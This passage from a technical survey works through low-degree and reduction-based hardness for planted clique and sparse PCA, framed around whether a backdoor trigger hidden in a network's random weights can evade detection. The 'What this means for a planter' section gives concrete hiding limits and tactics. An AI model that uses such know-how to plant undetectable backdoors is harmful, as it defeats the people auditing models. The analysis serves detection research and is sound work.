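The calculation is simplest if each vertex joins the clique independently with probability k/n, so that the clique has k vertices on average. Merrill and Tsilivis make the same simplification.

For a set S of pairs, let h_S be the product of the entries in S. On clean graphs the entries are independent ±1 coin flips, so h_S² is always 1, and h_S·h_T averages 0 whenever S and T differ. These functions are therefore perpendicular unit vectors, and the squared norm of a polynomial is the sum of its squared coordinates. The coordinate of L along h_S is E_Q[L·h_S], which equals E_P[h_S], the average of h_S over planted graphs.

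Suppose that the pairs in S touch v vertices between them. If all v vertices are in the clique, every entry in S is +1 and so is the product. If at least one of them is outside, at least one entry in S is still a fair coin flip, and the product averages 0. So

E_P[h_S] = (k/n)^v

For a triangle, this is 10^−12 when n = 1,000,000 and k = 100. No test could detect an average this small from one triangle, but the graph has about 1.7 × 10^17 triples of vertices to sum over.

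The squared advantage is the sum of (k/n)^(2v) over all sets S of between 1 and D pairs. There are about n^v/v! ways to choose v vertices. Let c(v) be the number of ways to draw at most D edges among v given vertices so that each has at least one edge. Then

Adv(D)² ≈ Σ (c(v)/v!) · (k²/n)^v

where v runs from 2 to 2D. If D is large enough to allow every pattern, c(v) is 1 for two vertices, 4 for three (a triangle and three paths), 41 for four and 768 for five.

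The sizes of the graph and the clique enter only through k²/n, which exceeds 1 exactly when k exceeds √n. This ratio is also the average number of vertices shared by two cliques planted independently in the same set of vertices. The general method in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) also computes the advantage from the overlap of two independent hidden structures.

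### The calculation at a million vertices

For k = 100, k²/n is 0.01. Single edges contribute 0.00005 to the squared advantage, patterns on three vertices contribute less than a millionth, and the later terms are even smaller. For k = 3,000, k²/n is 9, and the terms grow. Single edges contribute 40.5, and patterns of two edges about 1,185. The table gives the low-degree advantage for these two sizes and for k = 500, where k²/n is 0.25.

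| Degree D | k = 100 | k = 500 | k = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0071 | 0.18 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.0071 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.0071 | 0.21 | 178 |
| 20 | 0.0071 | about 5 | over 10^12 |

The degree-1 row corresponds to counting edges. A clique of 3,000 vertices raises the number of edges by 6.4 standard deviations, so a threshold halfway between the two averages misclassifies fewer than one graph in a thousand. For k = 100, even degree-20 polynomials do almost no better than counting edges.

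A clique of 100 is still far above the statistical limit of about 40, and the calculation reflects this if D is large enough. The number of patterns on v vertices grows like 2^(v²/2), which eventually outweighs any fixed ratio raised to the power v. For k = 100, the squared advantage passes 1 when D reaches about 80, because of terms from patterns on more than 20 vertices. In the picture with two independent cliques, these terms come from the extremely rare cases in which the cliques share that many vertices, and limiting D keeps those cases from dominating the sum.

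The same trade-off gives the result for large n. Let k = n^(1/2−ε), so that k²/n = n^(−2ε). For v up to 2ε log₂ n, there are at most 2^(v²/2) patterns on v vertices, which is at most n^(εv). For larger v, there are at most v^(2D) patterns with at most D edges, and this is also at most n^(εv) if D is below a small multiple of (log n)²/log log n. Every term is then at most n^(−εv), and the sum tends to 0. So for every fixed ε above 0, the low-degree advantage tends to 0 even at degrees well above log n.

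Merrill and Tsilivis reach the √n threshold by a shorter argument that leaves out the number of patterns. They reverse the two cases in their closing line, where they describe the sum of powers of k²/n as bounded when k is above √n. The sum is actually bounded when k is below √n.

### What a bounded advantage proves

A polynomial strongly separates P from Q if the gap between its average under P and its average under Q grows without limit relative to its standard deviation under both distributions. A threshold on such a polynomial detects planting with both error rates tending to 0. If Adv(D) stays bounded as n grows, the gap is at most a constant times the standard deviation on clean graphs, so no polynomial of degree D strongly separates the distributions. This theorem relies on no unproved assumption.

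A bounded advantage does not rule out every test that compares a low-degree polynomial with a threshold, because a few extreme values on rare clean graphs can inflate the polynomial's standard deviation without affecting how often it crosses the threshold. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) points out that thresholded polynomials are strictly more powerful than the tests that a bounded advantage rules out, and treats the failure of thresholded polynomials as stronger evidence of hardness.

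The low-degree conjecture, which Samuel Hopkins formulated in 2018, would extend the limits of low-degree polynomials to all fast algorithms. Mao states a version for graphs in which the planted distribution does not depend on how the vertices are numbered. If the advantage stays bounded for some D of at least (log n)^(1+c), with c above 0, then no polynomial-time test has both error rates tending to 0 once a fixed fraction of the entries, chosen at random, has been replaced by fresh coin flips. Mao disproved this general statement with a specially constructed distribution, so a bounded advantage is evidence that a particular problem is hard, but not proof. Choi and colleagues describe their own low-degree bounds as "conjectural evidence".

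In planted clique, the fresh coin flips remove some edges from the hidden group, so it is no longer a clique. If the replaced fraction is δ, a pair inside the group has an edge with probability 1 − δ/2. Each planted average shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ for every edge in the pattern, so the advantage can only fall. Strictly, the conjecture concerns this noisy version. Applying it to exact cliques also assumes that no fast algorithm exploits the fact that every pair in the group is connected.

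A large low-degree advantage does not prove that detection is possible. Suppose a planter replaces one graph in a thousand with a complete graph, in which every pair has an edge, and leaves the others clean. No test can have an advantage above 0.001. With a million vertices, however, the sum of all the entries has a standard deviation of about 707,000 on clean graphs, and planting raises its average by about 500 million. Its low-degree advantage is therefore about 707, entirely because of the rare complete graphs. An argument that relies on a large low-degree advantage also needs to check the polynomial's spread on planted graphs.

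### Common mistakes

The choice of degree can reverse the conclusion. In the table, a clique of 500 vertices looks undetectable at degrees 1 to 3, but the advantage is about 5 at degree 20. An algorithm can find cliques of this size by guessing three of their vertices and then applying the spectral method. For any clique size that is a fixed multiple of √n, however small, the advantage grows without limit as the degree D grows, which is consistent with the known algorithms. A bound at a fixed degree is therefore weak evidence about what polynomial-time algorithms can do. A large advantage at a degree far above log n does not suggest a fast algorithm either, because polynomials of such high degree can express exhaustive search.

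Another mistake is to confuse strong detection with weak detection. Choi and colleagues say a test achieves strong detection if the sum of its two error rates tends to 0. For weak detection, the sum only has to stay below 1 by a fixed amount, which keeps the test's advantage above a positive constant. A bounded low-degree advantage is evidence only against strong detection. For example, with a million vertices and k = 1,000, the low-degree advantage at degree 1 is about 0.71, and it stays there as n grows if k = √n. Yet a test that counts edges still has an advantage of about 0.28.

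A bounded low-degree advantage would not support a claim that a hidden trigger is undetectable, even in the weaker, o(1) sense that Choudhary and colleagues use. To support that claim, the low-degree advantage itself has to tend to 0, as it does for cliques of n^(1/2−ε) vertices.

A detection bound also does not locate the threshold for recovery. Counting edges detects the partly connected groups of Bresler and Jiang, and the low-degree advantage is unbounded even at degree 1, but no known fast algorithm finds these groups. For recovery, *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* instead uses the smallest average squared error with which a polynomial of degree D can estimate part of the hidden structure, such as whether a given vertex belongs to the group.

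### Gaussian entries

Entries of a weight matrix are real numbers, so a version with Gaussian noise is closer to the problem of inspecting a network. Choi and colleagues give each pair of vertices a number drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and add μ to the numbers of all pairs inside a hidden group of k vertices. Let M be the number of pairs that two independently chosen groups have in common. The squared advantage is then

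Adv(D)² = Σ μ^(2d) · E[M^d] / d!

where d runs from 1 to D. The signal strength μ and the overlap M now appear separately, which makes it possible to solve for the weakest signal that polynomials can detect.

Choi and colleagues find that some test can detect the signal once μ reaches about the smaller of n/k² and 1/√k, but low-degree polynomials succeed only when μ reaches about the smaller of n/k² and 1. With n = 1,000,000 and k = 3,000, these thresholds are about 0.02 and 0.11, and signals between them are conjectured to be hard to detect. With k = 100, the hard range runs from about 0.1 to about 1.

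These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the thresholds ignore constants and logarithms. For example, the fast test that matches the threshold of 1 uses the largest entry. A clean matrix of this size has 500 billion entries, the largest of which is typically about 7, so this test needs a shift several times larger than 1.

A threshold calculated for Gaussian entries can carry over to data with other kinds of noise without a new calculation. Choi and colleagues measure how far a shifted entry differs from a clean one by the chi-square divergence, the average over clean entries of (p/q − 1)², where p and q are the probabilities of a value with and without the shift. For a broad family of noise distributions, they prove that two models with the same hidden structure and the same divergence have exactly the same ‖L‖. The models' low-degree norms also agree up to a constant factor,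 under a condition on the degree.

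## Sparse PCA: how strong a hidden direction in a weight matrix must be

In the Gaussian model of Choi and colleagues, the planter raises the average of the entries in a hidden block. A planter who controls a network's random weights can instead leave every average at zero and make the weights vary slightly more along one secret direction. If that direction involves only a few coordinates, statisticians call the problem of detecting it sparse principal component analysis (PCA). Iain Johnstone and Arthur Lu proposed the sparse version in 2004 because ordinary PCA, which finds the direction along which data vary most, breaks down when the data have about as many coordinates as samples. Goldwasser and colleagues base one of their backdoors, in a network with a single hidden layer, on the hardness of sparse PCA.

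### The test

A detector receives m vectors with d coordinates each. In the null distribution, N(0, I), every coordinate is an independent standard Gaussian. In the planted distribution, the vectors come from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is a secret unit vector with k nonzero coordinates, each equal to +1/√k or −1/√k. The spike strength θ is the extra variance along v, so the variance is 1 + θ in that direction and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

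A planter can make such a vector x by drawing a clean one, z, and adding a random multiple of v:

x = z + √θ · g · v

where g is a new standard Gaussian number for each vector.

In a network, each vector holds the incoming weights of one neuron, which multiplies its inputs by these weights and adds up the results. So m is the number of neurons in a layer and d is the number of inputs. The example below uses a layer with d = 4,096 and m = 16,384, a plausible size for a language model, and a secret direction with k = 40. The layer's weights are scaled so that clean ones have variance 1. If θ is 0.3, planting the direction changes only 40 of each neuron's 4,096 weights, typically by about 0.09.

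Anyone who knows v can easily detect the planting by projecting each neuron's weights onto v and averaging the squares of the results. On a clean matrix, this average has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/m), or 0.011. Planting with θ = 0.3 raises it by 27 standard deviations.

### What each method needs

When v is unknown, most tests start from the sample covariance matrix. This is a d × d table whose entry for two coordinates is the average of their product over the m vectors. On clean data, the diagonal entries are close to 1 and the others are close to 0. Planting adds θ/k to the diagonal entries of the k hidden coordinates, and θ/k or −θ/k to the entry for each pair of them. The thresholds below ignore constant factors, and "log" is the natural logarithm.

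The simplest way to look for v is to check each coordinate's variance separately. Each hidden coordinate's variance rises by θ/k, while clean variances fluctuate by about 1/√m. Among d coordinates, some clean ones deviate by √(log d) times as much, so the hidden coordinates stand out once θ reaches about k√(log d / m), which is 0.90 in the example.

Pairs of coordinates give a better test. At θ = k/√m, or 0.31, planting shifts the covariance of each hidden pair by one standard deviation. This is too small a shift for any one of the 780 hidden pairs to stand out among 8.4 million, but together they form a k × k block, like a planted clique in a graph's adjacency matrix. Covariance thresholding sets all the small entries to zero and computes the top eigenvalue or eigenvector of what remains. A cut-off of two standard deviations keeps about 5% of the clean entries and 16% of the hidden ones,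 which makes the block more prominent. *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) describes covariance thresholding as still the best known polynomial-time algorithm for very sparse directions.

Covariance thresholding depends on the clean covariance matrix being the identity. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026) constructs a different clean covariance matrix for which the method returns a direction perpendicular to the hidden one at least half the time, even with plenty of samples.

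Semidefinite programming, a convex optimisation method, reaches about the same threshold and can also certify that no sparse direction has a large variance. General-purpose solvers need at least about d⁴ steps to do this. Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, reduce the time to about d² for small k, with a looser guarantee. In the example, d⁴ is about 3 × 10^14 and d² is about 17 million. Their work does not lower the spike strength at which fast detection becomes possible.

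The top eigenvalue of the full covariance matrix is the largest variance of the data along any direction, and it makes no use of sparsity. On clean data it is well above 1, because among so many directions some have high variance by chance. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact values for large matrices. The top eigenvalue is (1 + √(d/m))² on clean data and stays there after planting unless θ exceeds √(d/m), in which case it becomes (1 + θ)(1 + d/(mθ)). In the example, the clean value is 2.25 and the threshold is 0.5. A spike of 0.4 leaves the top eigenvalue at about 2.25, while a spike of 0.8 raises it to 2.36, and random variation in it is only about 0.004.

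Exhaustive search computes the variance along every direction with k nonzero coordinates of equal magnitude. There are fewer than (2d)^k such directions, so the largest chance deviation in variance is about √(k log d) times the typical deviation along a single direction. The search succeeds once θ reaches about √(k log d / m), or about 0.14 in the example, but it would have to check about 10^108 directions there. Statisticians have proved that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, no test can reliably detect a weaker sparse spike.

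The table gives the four thresholds for several values of k in the same layer.

| k | Exhaustive search | Single-coordinate variances | Covariance thresholding | Top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.32 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 11 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

For k = 40, the hard range runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.31, but these figures omit constants that matter at this size. By a standard tail bound, a clean matrix almost never has a variance above 1.27 along any of the 10^108 directions, so exhaustive search is sure to work only when θ is above about 0.27. A rough calculation that treats the covariances as independent suggests that covariance thresholding needs a θ of about 0.43. The hard range therefore exists, but its ends could easily be off by a factor of two.

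### What this means for a planter

To hide a trigger from fast tests, a planter has to keep θ below about 0.3. The spread of the weights along the secret direction is then at most 14% larger than elsewhere, and the trigger's entire effect on the output has to come from this small excess. If the trigger still works with θ below 0.14, hiding it requires no complexity assumption, because even exhaustive search fails.

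All four thresholds are proportional to 1/√m, so a layer with four times as many neurons halves the largest spike she can hide. Spreading the direction over more coordinates helps her at first, because it weakens the signal in each pair of coordinates. Once k passes √d, which is 64 here, the top eigenvalue becomes the best fast test. A larger k then no longer raises the limit of 0.5, but it still raises the threshold for exhaustive search. The two thresholds meet at k = 500, where the formulas leave no hard range.

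The signs of v also affect how easy it is to detect. If all its nonzero coordinates are positive, a detector can add up each neuron's weights and check whether the sums vary too much. In the example, with θ = 0.3, planting such a v raises the average squared sum by only 0.27 standard deviations if k = 40, but by 3.3 if k = 500. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) points out that the one-signed version appears to be strictly easier when k is large. A planter with a large k should therefore choose the signs at random.

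As in the toy example, adding up the squared weights does somewhat better than guessing, even inside the hard range. Planting raises the expected sum by mθ, and the sum has a standard deviation of about √(2md). For the layer above, the advantage is about 0.08 at θ = 0.14 and 0.17 at θ = 0.31. Wein notes that such weak detection is easy whenever θ is a fixed multiple of √(d/m). The advantage of this test tends to 0 only if θ becomes small compared with √(d/m) as the layer grows. Keeping θ below k/√m ensures this when k is much smaller than √d, but in this layer k = 40 is not much smaller than √d = 64.

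### Turning a graph into a weight matrix

The main evidence that fast tests cannot reach 0.14 comes from reductions that convert a graph into a list of vectors. Because of these reductions, a fast test for sparse PCA that reached 0.14 would refute the planted clique conjecture.

Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, gave the first such result for polynomial-time tests in general. They start with a graph on N vertices that may contain a clique of slightly fewer than √N vertices, and write it as a matrix of +1s and −1s. They take a rectangular block of this matrix whose rows and columns correspond to different vertices. Each column becomes a sample and each row a coordinate, and they choose the number of rows so that about k of them correspond to clique vertices. They then flip the sign of each column at random and add rows of random +1s and −1s to reach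 d coordinates.

If the graph has no clique, every entry is a coin flip and the variance is 1 in every direction. If it has one, a column that belongs to a clique vertex has the same sign in all k clique rows, so its squared projection onto v is k instead of about 1. Slightly fewer than one in √N columns belong to clique vertices, so the variance along v rises by a little less than k/√N. Since m is proportional to N, the spike is just below k/√m, where the known fast tests stop working.

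However, the samples' entries are all +1 or −1 rather than Gaussian, and a few columns carry the whole signal. The result therefore rules out only tests that must work for a broad family of distributions with Gaussian-like tails. It leaves open whether a test designed for exactly Gaussian weights could do better, which a planter who imitates standard random initialisation needs to know.

Converting the columns to Gaussian vectors one at a time cannot close this gap. The clean and planted distributions of a single column differ by a total variation distance of about k/m, and no conversion can increase that distance. The resulting θ could therefore be at most about k/m, or 0.002 in the example.

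Later reductions mixed the columns with random rotations, which raised the limit to k²/m. Brennan and Bresler explain this limit by comparing the signal's total squared size before and after the conversion. In the clique's matrix it is about k². In a list of m vectors it is about θm, so a conversion that preserves it gives θ = k²/m. In the example this is about 0.1, below even the threshold for exhaustive search, so such a reduction would show no computational gap there. In the covariance matrix, scaled so that its entries have variance 1, the signal's total squared size is θ²m. Equating this with k² gives θ = k/√m, or 0.31 in the example.

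Brennan and Bresler therefore turn the graph into a covariance matrix first and produce the vectors from that. They fill in the diagonal of the graph's matrix, which is empty because no vertex has an edge to itself, and hide the new entries by embedding the matrix in a larger random one. Next they make three noisier copies of the result and replace the entries with Gaussian numbers, whose average is slightly higher where both vertices belong to the clique. This step doesn't require knowing which vertices those are. They then randomly rotate two of the copies and add all three together, which gives a matrix distributed almost exactly like the covariance matrix of sparse PCA data. Finally, they multiply its matrix square root by a random rotation to get m vectors with the right Gaussian distribution, and add coordinates of pure noise.

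"Almost exactly" refers to total variation distance. If the errors for clean and planted inputs add up to δ, a sparse PCA test with advantage A becomes a clique test with advantage at least A − δ. So, assuming the conjecture, the advantage of every fast test tends to 0 in the range the theorem covers, which is the o(1) form of undetectability.

This reduction works for the Gaussian model itself, and it can start from a much weaker assumption than the full planted clique conjecture. A fast test that beat k/√m for directions with m^0.01 nonzero coordinates would detect planted cliques of about N^0.03 vertices, far below √N. The gap for very sparse directions could therefore remain even if someone found a much better clique algorithm.

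The reduction works only when m is much larger than N³, because the entries of a clean covariance matrix behave like independent Gaussians only in that range. With m = 16,384, the graph would need far fewer than 25 vertices, so it could not contain a clique of 40. A second reduction in the same paper covers every k well below √m, but it requires at least as many coordinates as vectors and lets k and θ vary slightly. In *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018), Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel had already proved matching lower bounds for k well above √m, where the top eigenvalue is the best fast test.

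*Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation* (Bresler and Harbuzova, 2025) summarises what these reductions cover when there are at least as many vectors as coordinates. The reductions derive hardness from planted clique across the whole hard range if m grows in proportion to d, or at least as fast as d³. For growth rates in between, they cover only k up to about m^(1/6), which is 5 in the example. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 neurons is consistent with both proportional growth and growth as d^(7/6), because 16,384 is both 4d and d^(7/6), so the matrix alone does not determine which case applies. The theorems apply to k = 40 if wider versions of the network keep four neurons per input, but not if the number of neurons grows as d^(7/6).

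Bresler and Harbuzova also prove reductions in the opposite direction, from sparse PCA to a single symmetric Gaussian matrix with a planted sparse signal. When m is proportional to d, or much larger than d³, the two problems have equivalent computational thresholds, so a fast algorithm that beat the threshold for one problem would lead to a fast algorithm that beats it for the other.

### How hard the search is at real layer widths

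All these theorems describe what happens as d grows. For a layer of fixed size, the practical question is how many steps the best slow algorithm takes.

Ding and colleagues give a family of algorithms that lie between checking single coordinates and exhaustive search. They choose a number ℓ between 1 and k, go through every pattern of ℓ coordinates with signs, and compute the variance along each. A pattern that matches ℓ of the hidden coordinates has extra variance θℓ/k. The largest chance deviation among all the patterns is about √(ℓ log d / m). The signal therefore wins once ℓ reaches about

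k² log d / (θ²m)

and the running time is roughly d^ℓ. In the example with k = 40, the required ℓ falls from 40 at θ = 0.14, which is exhaustive search, to about 8 at θ = 0.31. There are about 2.5 × 10^26 signed patterns of 8 coordinates. That is out of reach for most defenders, but it is only about 2^88, and cryptographers usually want at least 2^128.

If θ is a fixed fraction of √(d/m), the required ℓ is proportional to (k²/d) log d, and Ding and colleagues summarise the running time as roughly exp(k²/d). At d = 4,096, k²/d is about 10 for k = 200 and about 61 for k = 500. Taken literally, the formula gives about 17,000 steps for k = 200 and about 3 × 10^26 for k = 500.

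The summary leaves out constants and powers of log d, which at this layer size determine whether the search is feasible. The first figure would make the search easy on a laptop, but for k = 200 and θ just below 0.5, the formula for ℓ gives about 81, and there are about 10^195 signed patterns of 81 coordinates. The proven guarantee multiplies ℓ by a further 25. At this layer size and θ = 0.5, the guarantee applies only for k up to about 19, where covariance thresholding should already work.

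The matching lower bound has similar limits. Ding and colleagues prove that, when θ is below √(d/m) by a fixed factor, polynomials of degree up to about k²/d cannot strongly separate planted from clean data as d grows. For k = 200 that covers degrees up to about 10, barely above the usual benchmark for polynomial time, log d, which is 8.3 here. For k = 500 it covers degrees up to about 61, but by the formulas in the table, exhaustive search does not beat the top eigenvalue at any spike strength for that k. For weaker spikes the bound extends to degree k²/(θ²m). With k = 40, this is only about 5 at θ = 0.14 and close to 1 near the top of the hard range.

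Hardness as d grows therefore gives a planter much less protection at d = 4,096 than the asymptotic theory suggests. She can choose a spike that the standard fast tests miss, but the theorems do not establish how many steps a determined defender would need. Her advantage grows slowly with layer width. The gap between exhaustive search and the best fast test, measured as a ratio, is widest when k is √d, where it equals d^(1/4)/√(log d). That ratio is 2.8 for 4,096 inputs and would be only 8.5 for a million.

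## Judging how far a predicted hardness result can be trusted

For sparse PCA, reductions from planted clique and low-degree calculations largely agree on where fast detection stops working. For many other structures that could be hidden among random weights, nobody has found a reduction, and the main evidence that detection is hard is a low-degree calculation. Concluding from such a calculation that every fast algorithm fails requires the low-degree conjecture, and Mao disproved the standard version of that conjecture in July 2026. Low-degree predictions still match the best known algorithms for many problems, so a reader has to judge whether a new problem resembles those or the known exceptions.

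### The low-degree conjecture

Hopkins's conjecture concerns a null distribution Q and a planted distribution P on graphs with n vertices, or on similar arrays of data. It has three conditions:

- Under Q, the entries are independent draws from one distribution. Statisticians call Q a product distribution.
- Renumbering the vertices does not change P.
- The test must tolerate noise. With a fixed probability ε, each entry of a planted graph gives way to a fresh draw from Q before the test begins.

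Under these conditions, a low-degree advantage that stays bounded at degrees somewhat above log n is supposed to rule out strong detection in polynomial time, whatever the value of ε.

Under a stronger version, if the advantage stays bounded up to degree D, any successful test should need about n^D steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Ding and colleagues' lower bound for sparse PCA is evidence about running times only if something like this version holds.

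A proof of the conjecture, like a proof that planted clique is hard, would also show that P differs from NP, so in practice researchers can only look for counterexamples. They also apply the conjecture to problems that don't meet its conditions. Wein notes that planted clique lacks the required kind of noise and that sparse PCA does not quite have the required symmetry.

### Why researchers trust the predictions

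Wein lists dozens of problems in which low-degree polynomials fail roughly where the known fast algorithms do. They include community detection, tensor problems, sparse regression and optimisation on random graphs. For several of them, researchers have also proved that polynomials of degree about log n succeed wherever fast algorithms succeed. These proofs matter as much as the lower bounds, because the failure of polynomials is little evidence of hardness in a problem where they never work. The stronger version has less support, since Wein knew of no proof that polynomials of higher degree match the known algorithms that take longer than polynomial time.

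It is useful to check that the low-degree method also gives the right answer when fast tests can reach the statistical limit. Choi and colleagues studied eleven groups of structures hidden in Gaussian noise. In seven of them, including perfect matchings and spanning trees, fast tests reach the statistical limit, and the low-degree threshold coincides with it. In the other four, all variants of cliques or thickened paths and cycles, the low-degree threshold lies above the statistical limit and matches the best known fast test. For a single clique, an earlier reduction from planted clique gives the same threshold.

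Low-degree predictions also tend to agree with lower bounds for sum-of-squares programs and statistical-query algorithms, but this agreement adds limited support because the methods overlap. Many sum-of-squares lower bounds, including the one for planted clique, contain a low-degree calculation as a step in the proof. For statistical queries, a 2021 theorem shows that under mild conditions the standard way of proving lower bounds is equivalent to bounding the low-degree advantage. Where the methods differ, statistical-query predictions have sometimes been wrong. For planted constraint satisfaction problems, statistical-query algorithms need quadratically more constraints than the best known fast algorithms.

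The most precise result concerns planted clique. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, assume only that no polynomial-time test has an advantage above a fixed constant when k is n^(1/2−α), for any fixed α between 0 and 1/2. They prove that the best advantage of a fast test is then about 0.28k²/n, up to a factor that tends to 1. Counting edges achieves this advantage. So if the planted clique conjecture is true, low-degree polynomials correctly predict both the threshold and the best advantage of a fast test. The theorem is not evidence for the conjecture, because it assumes the conjecture is true.

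Nagda and Raghavendra also show that a planter can hide a clique better than the usual method does. By slightly changing how often each planted graph occurs and then adding a little noise that roughly preserves the clique's size, she can push the advantage of every fast test below any chosen fixed power of 1/n. The small advantage from counting edges therefore comes from the usual planted distribution, and a planter who controls the distribution can remove it.

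### Exact algebra on data without noise

The oldest counterexample uses linear equations modulo 2. A detector receives m equations in n unknown bits, each of the form x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = b with three randomly chosen unknowns. In the null distribution, every b is a coin flip. In the planted distribution, one secret assignment satisfies every equation. Once m is a few times n, random equations almost always contradict each other, and Gaussian elimination quickly detects this. Low-degree polynomials need about n^1.5 equations to tell the two distributions apart. For 10,000 unknowns, elimination succeeds with 20,000 equations, while polynomials need on the order of a million.

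Elimination finds a contradiction by adding equations until all the unknowns cancel. If we write the right-hand sides as +1 and −1, adding equations corresponds to multiplying these signs, so a combination of 1,000 equations is a polynomial of degree 1,000. This high degree makes the method fragile to noise. Replacing 1% of the right-hand sides with coin flips lowers the average of this product in the planted case from 1 to 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Elimination then finds contradictions in both planted and clean systems. Researchers believe this noisy problem really is hard below n^1.5 equations.

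Lattice-basis reduction, an algorithm that finds short integer combinations of given vectors, exploits exactness in another way. In 2022, Ilias Zadik and colleagues used it on a clustering problem in which every sample has a projection of exactly +1 or −1 onto a secret direction. Any d + 1 samples in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation with computable coefficients. The unknown +1s and −1s must satisfy the same relation, and lattice-basis reduction finds them because they are the only small integers that do. Wein reports that in an equivalent version of the problem with n samples, low-degree methods need d to be well below √n, while lattice-basis reduction works for every d up to n − 1. It needs the coefficients to many digits, so it too fails when the projections are even slightly noisy, and such examples are the reason for the noise condition.

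### Codes that survive noise

Error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some symbols have changed. They are a natural source of counterexamples because a codeword can look random in every small part and still be recognisable as a whole.

Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, used codes to test two of Hopkins's conditions, noise and symmetry. For real-valued data, Hopkins's original noise replaced a small share of the entries and left the rest exact. A single exact real number can store a lot of data in its digits, so a test could still recover the planted message from the untouched entries. Later versions of the conjecture therefore add a little Gaussian noise to every entry. Holmgren and Wein also showed that the symmetry condition is necessary. In a suitable code, any small set of bits in a random codeword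 are independent coin flips, so the low-degree advantage is 0. A decoder can still detect a slightly corrupted codeword, because random strings are far from every codeword. Shuffling the positions would defeat an ordinary decoder, which depends on the position of each bit.

Błasiok, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, later gave an example that closely resembles the equations above. The low-degree method predicts exponential hardness for their noisy systems, but a polynomial-time algorithm solves them. The equations are arranged in a special way rather than at random, so the example lacks the symmetry that the conjecture requires.

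Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, built a code that can still be decoded after shuffling. It stores the values of a secret polynomial over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Any small set of those values is independent and uniform, so the low-degree advantage is exactly 0 up to degree n^(1−O(ε)), where ε is the noise rate. The stronger version of the conjecture then predicts that detection takes nearly exponential time. But decoding needs only about log n rows of the graph's matrix. A detector can try every ordered choice of that many rows and run a fast decoder on each, which takes n^(O(log n)) steps.

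This disproved the stronger version but left the polynomial-time version open. For rectangular matrices, where rows and columns are shuffled separately, the same idea does give a polynomial-time test. That case is closer to a layer's weights, where rows correspond to neurons and columns to inputs.

### When the clean entries depend on each other

Buhai and colleagues gave another example, using random matrices whose entries are weakly dependent even in the null distribution. The low-degree advantage tends to 0 for degrees up to about n^(1/3), yet the largest eigenvalue distinguishes planted matrices from null ones, even with noise. Polynomials of degree about log n can approximate the largest eigenvalue only when it exceeds the others by a fixed percentage.

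Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, found that the low-degree method fails on a problem not designed around a code. A detector receives vectors in n dimensions. Each clean vector is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random scale. In the planted distribution, a small share of the vectors lie in a subspace of very few dimensions, and in the simplest case they lie exactly at the origin. In that case, with n = 10,000 and a share of 1%, about 920 vectors are enough for detection. About nine of them lie at the origin, where clean vectors almost never fall, so the detector only has to count the vectors there.

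The low-degree advantage nevertheless stays bounded up to degrees of order √n/log n in this case. A polynomial that reacts to points in one tiny region and ignores the rest must have a very high degree, and the other 99% of the planted vectors can offset the effect of the remaining 1% on ordinary averages. Counting also tolerates noise, since it still works if the vectors move slightly or if a fixed fraction of them are replaced by clean ones.

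The problem falls outside Hopkins's conjecture because the coordinates of a clean vector share one random scale, so they are not independent. Researchers have often applied the low-degree method to such problems anyway. The example is a reason for caution about low-degree predictions for network weights when some neurons in the clean distribution have much larger weights than others.

### A linear-time test that breaks the standard conjecture

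Each of these examples left at least one way to defend the polynomial-time conjecture for graphs. But Mao's example meets all of the conjecture's conditions, since each edge of a clean graph is an independent coin flip, the planted distribution is symmetric, and the test still works after noise is added.

Every vertex has a secret point, a string of bits whose length is proportional to log n. Fixed polynomials of degree r modulo 2 map this point to a longer string. A randomly chosen formula combines the longer strings of two vertices into one bit, which determines whether they share an edge. Any small set of the longer strings is linearly independent, so any small set of edges behaves as independent coin flips. The low-degree advantage is therefore exactly 0 up to a degree proportional to (log n)^(r−1), for any fixed r ≥ 3.

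The test picks a number of anchor vertices proportional to log n, and about √n other vertices. For each other vertex, it makes a column of bits that record which anchors the vertex is connected to, then appends products of several of these bits. It then uses Gaussian elimination to check whether some of the columns add up to zero modulo 2. In a clean graph they almost never do. In a planted graph, each bit and each product is a low-degree polynomial in the vertex's short secret point. Such polynomials span a space with fewer dimensions than there are columns, so some columns must add up to zero.

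Gaussian elimination tolerates noise here because each column depends on so few edges. If a column uses 40 edges and noise replaces 1% of them, the column stays intact with probability 0.99^40, or about two thirds. The intact columns alone are linearly dependent, and adding damaged columns cannot change that. The test does not need the secret points or the original numbering of the vertices. It takes about n² steps, which is linear in the size of the graph. It works only if the noise rate is below some constant, but the conjecture covered every fixed noise rate, so the test disproves it.

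Mao developed the construction in discussions with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and used GPT 6 to reduce the running time from polynomial to linear. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after noise is added, but nobody has found a natural condition that does this.

### What researchers have proved in place of the conjecture

Several theorems from 2026 show that, under extra conditions, a vanishing low-degree advantage rules out other algorithms as well as low-degree polynomials. All of these theorems require noise.

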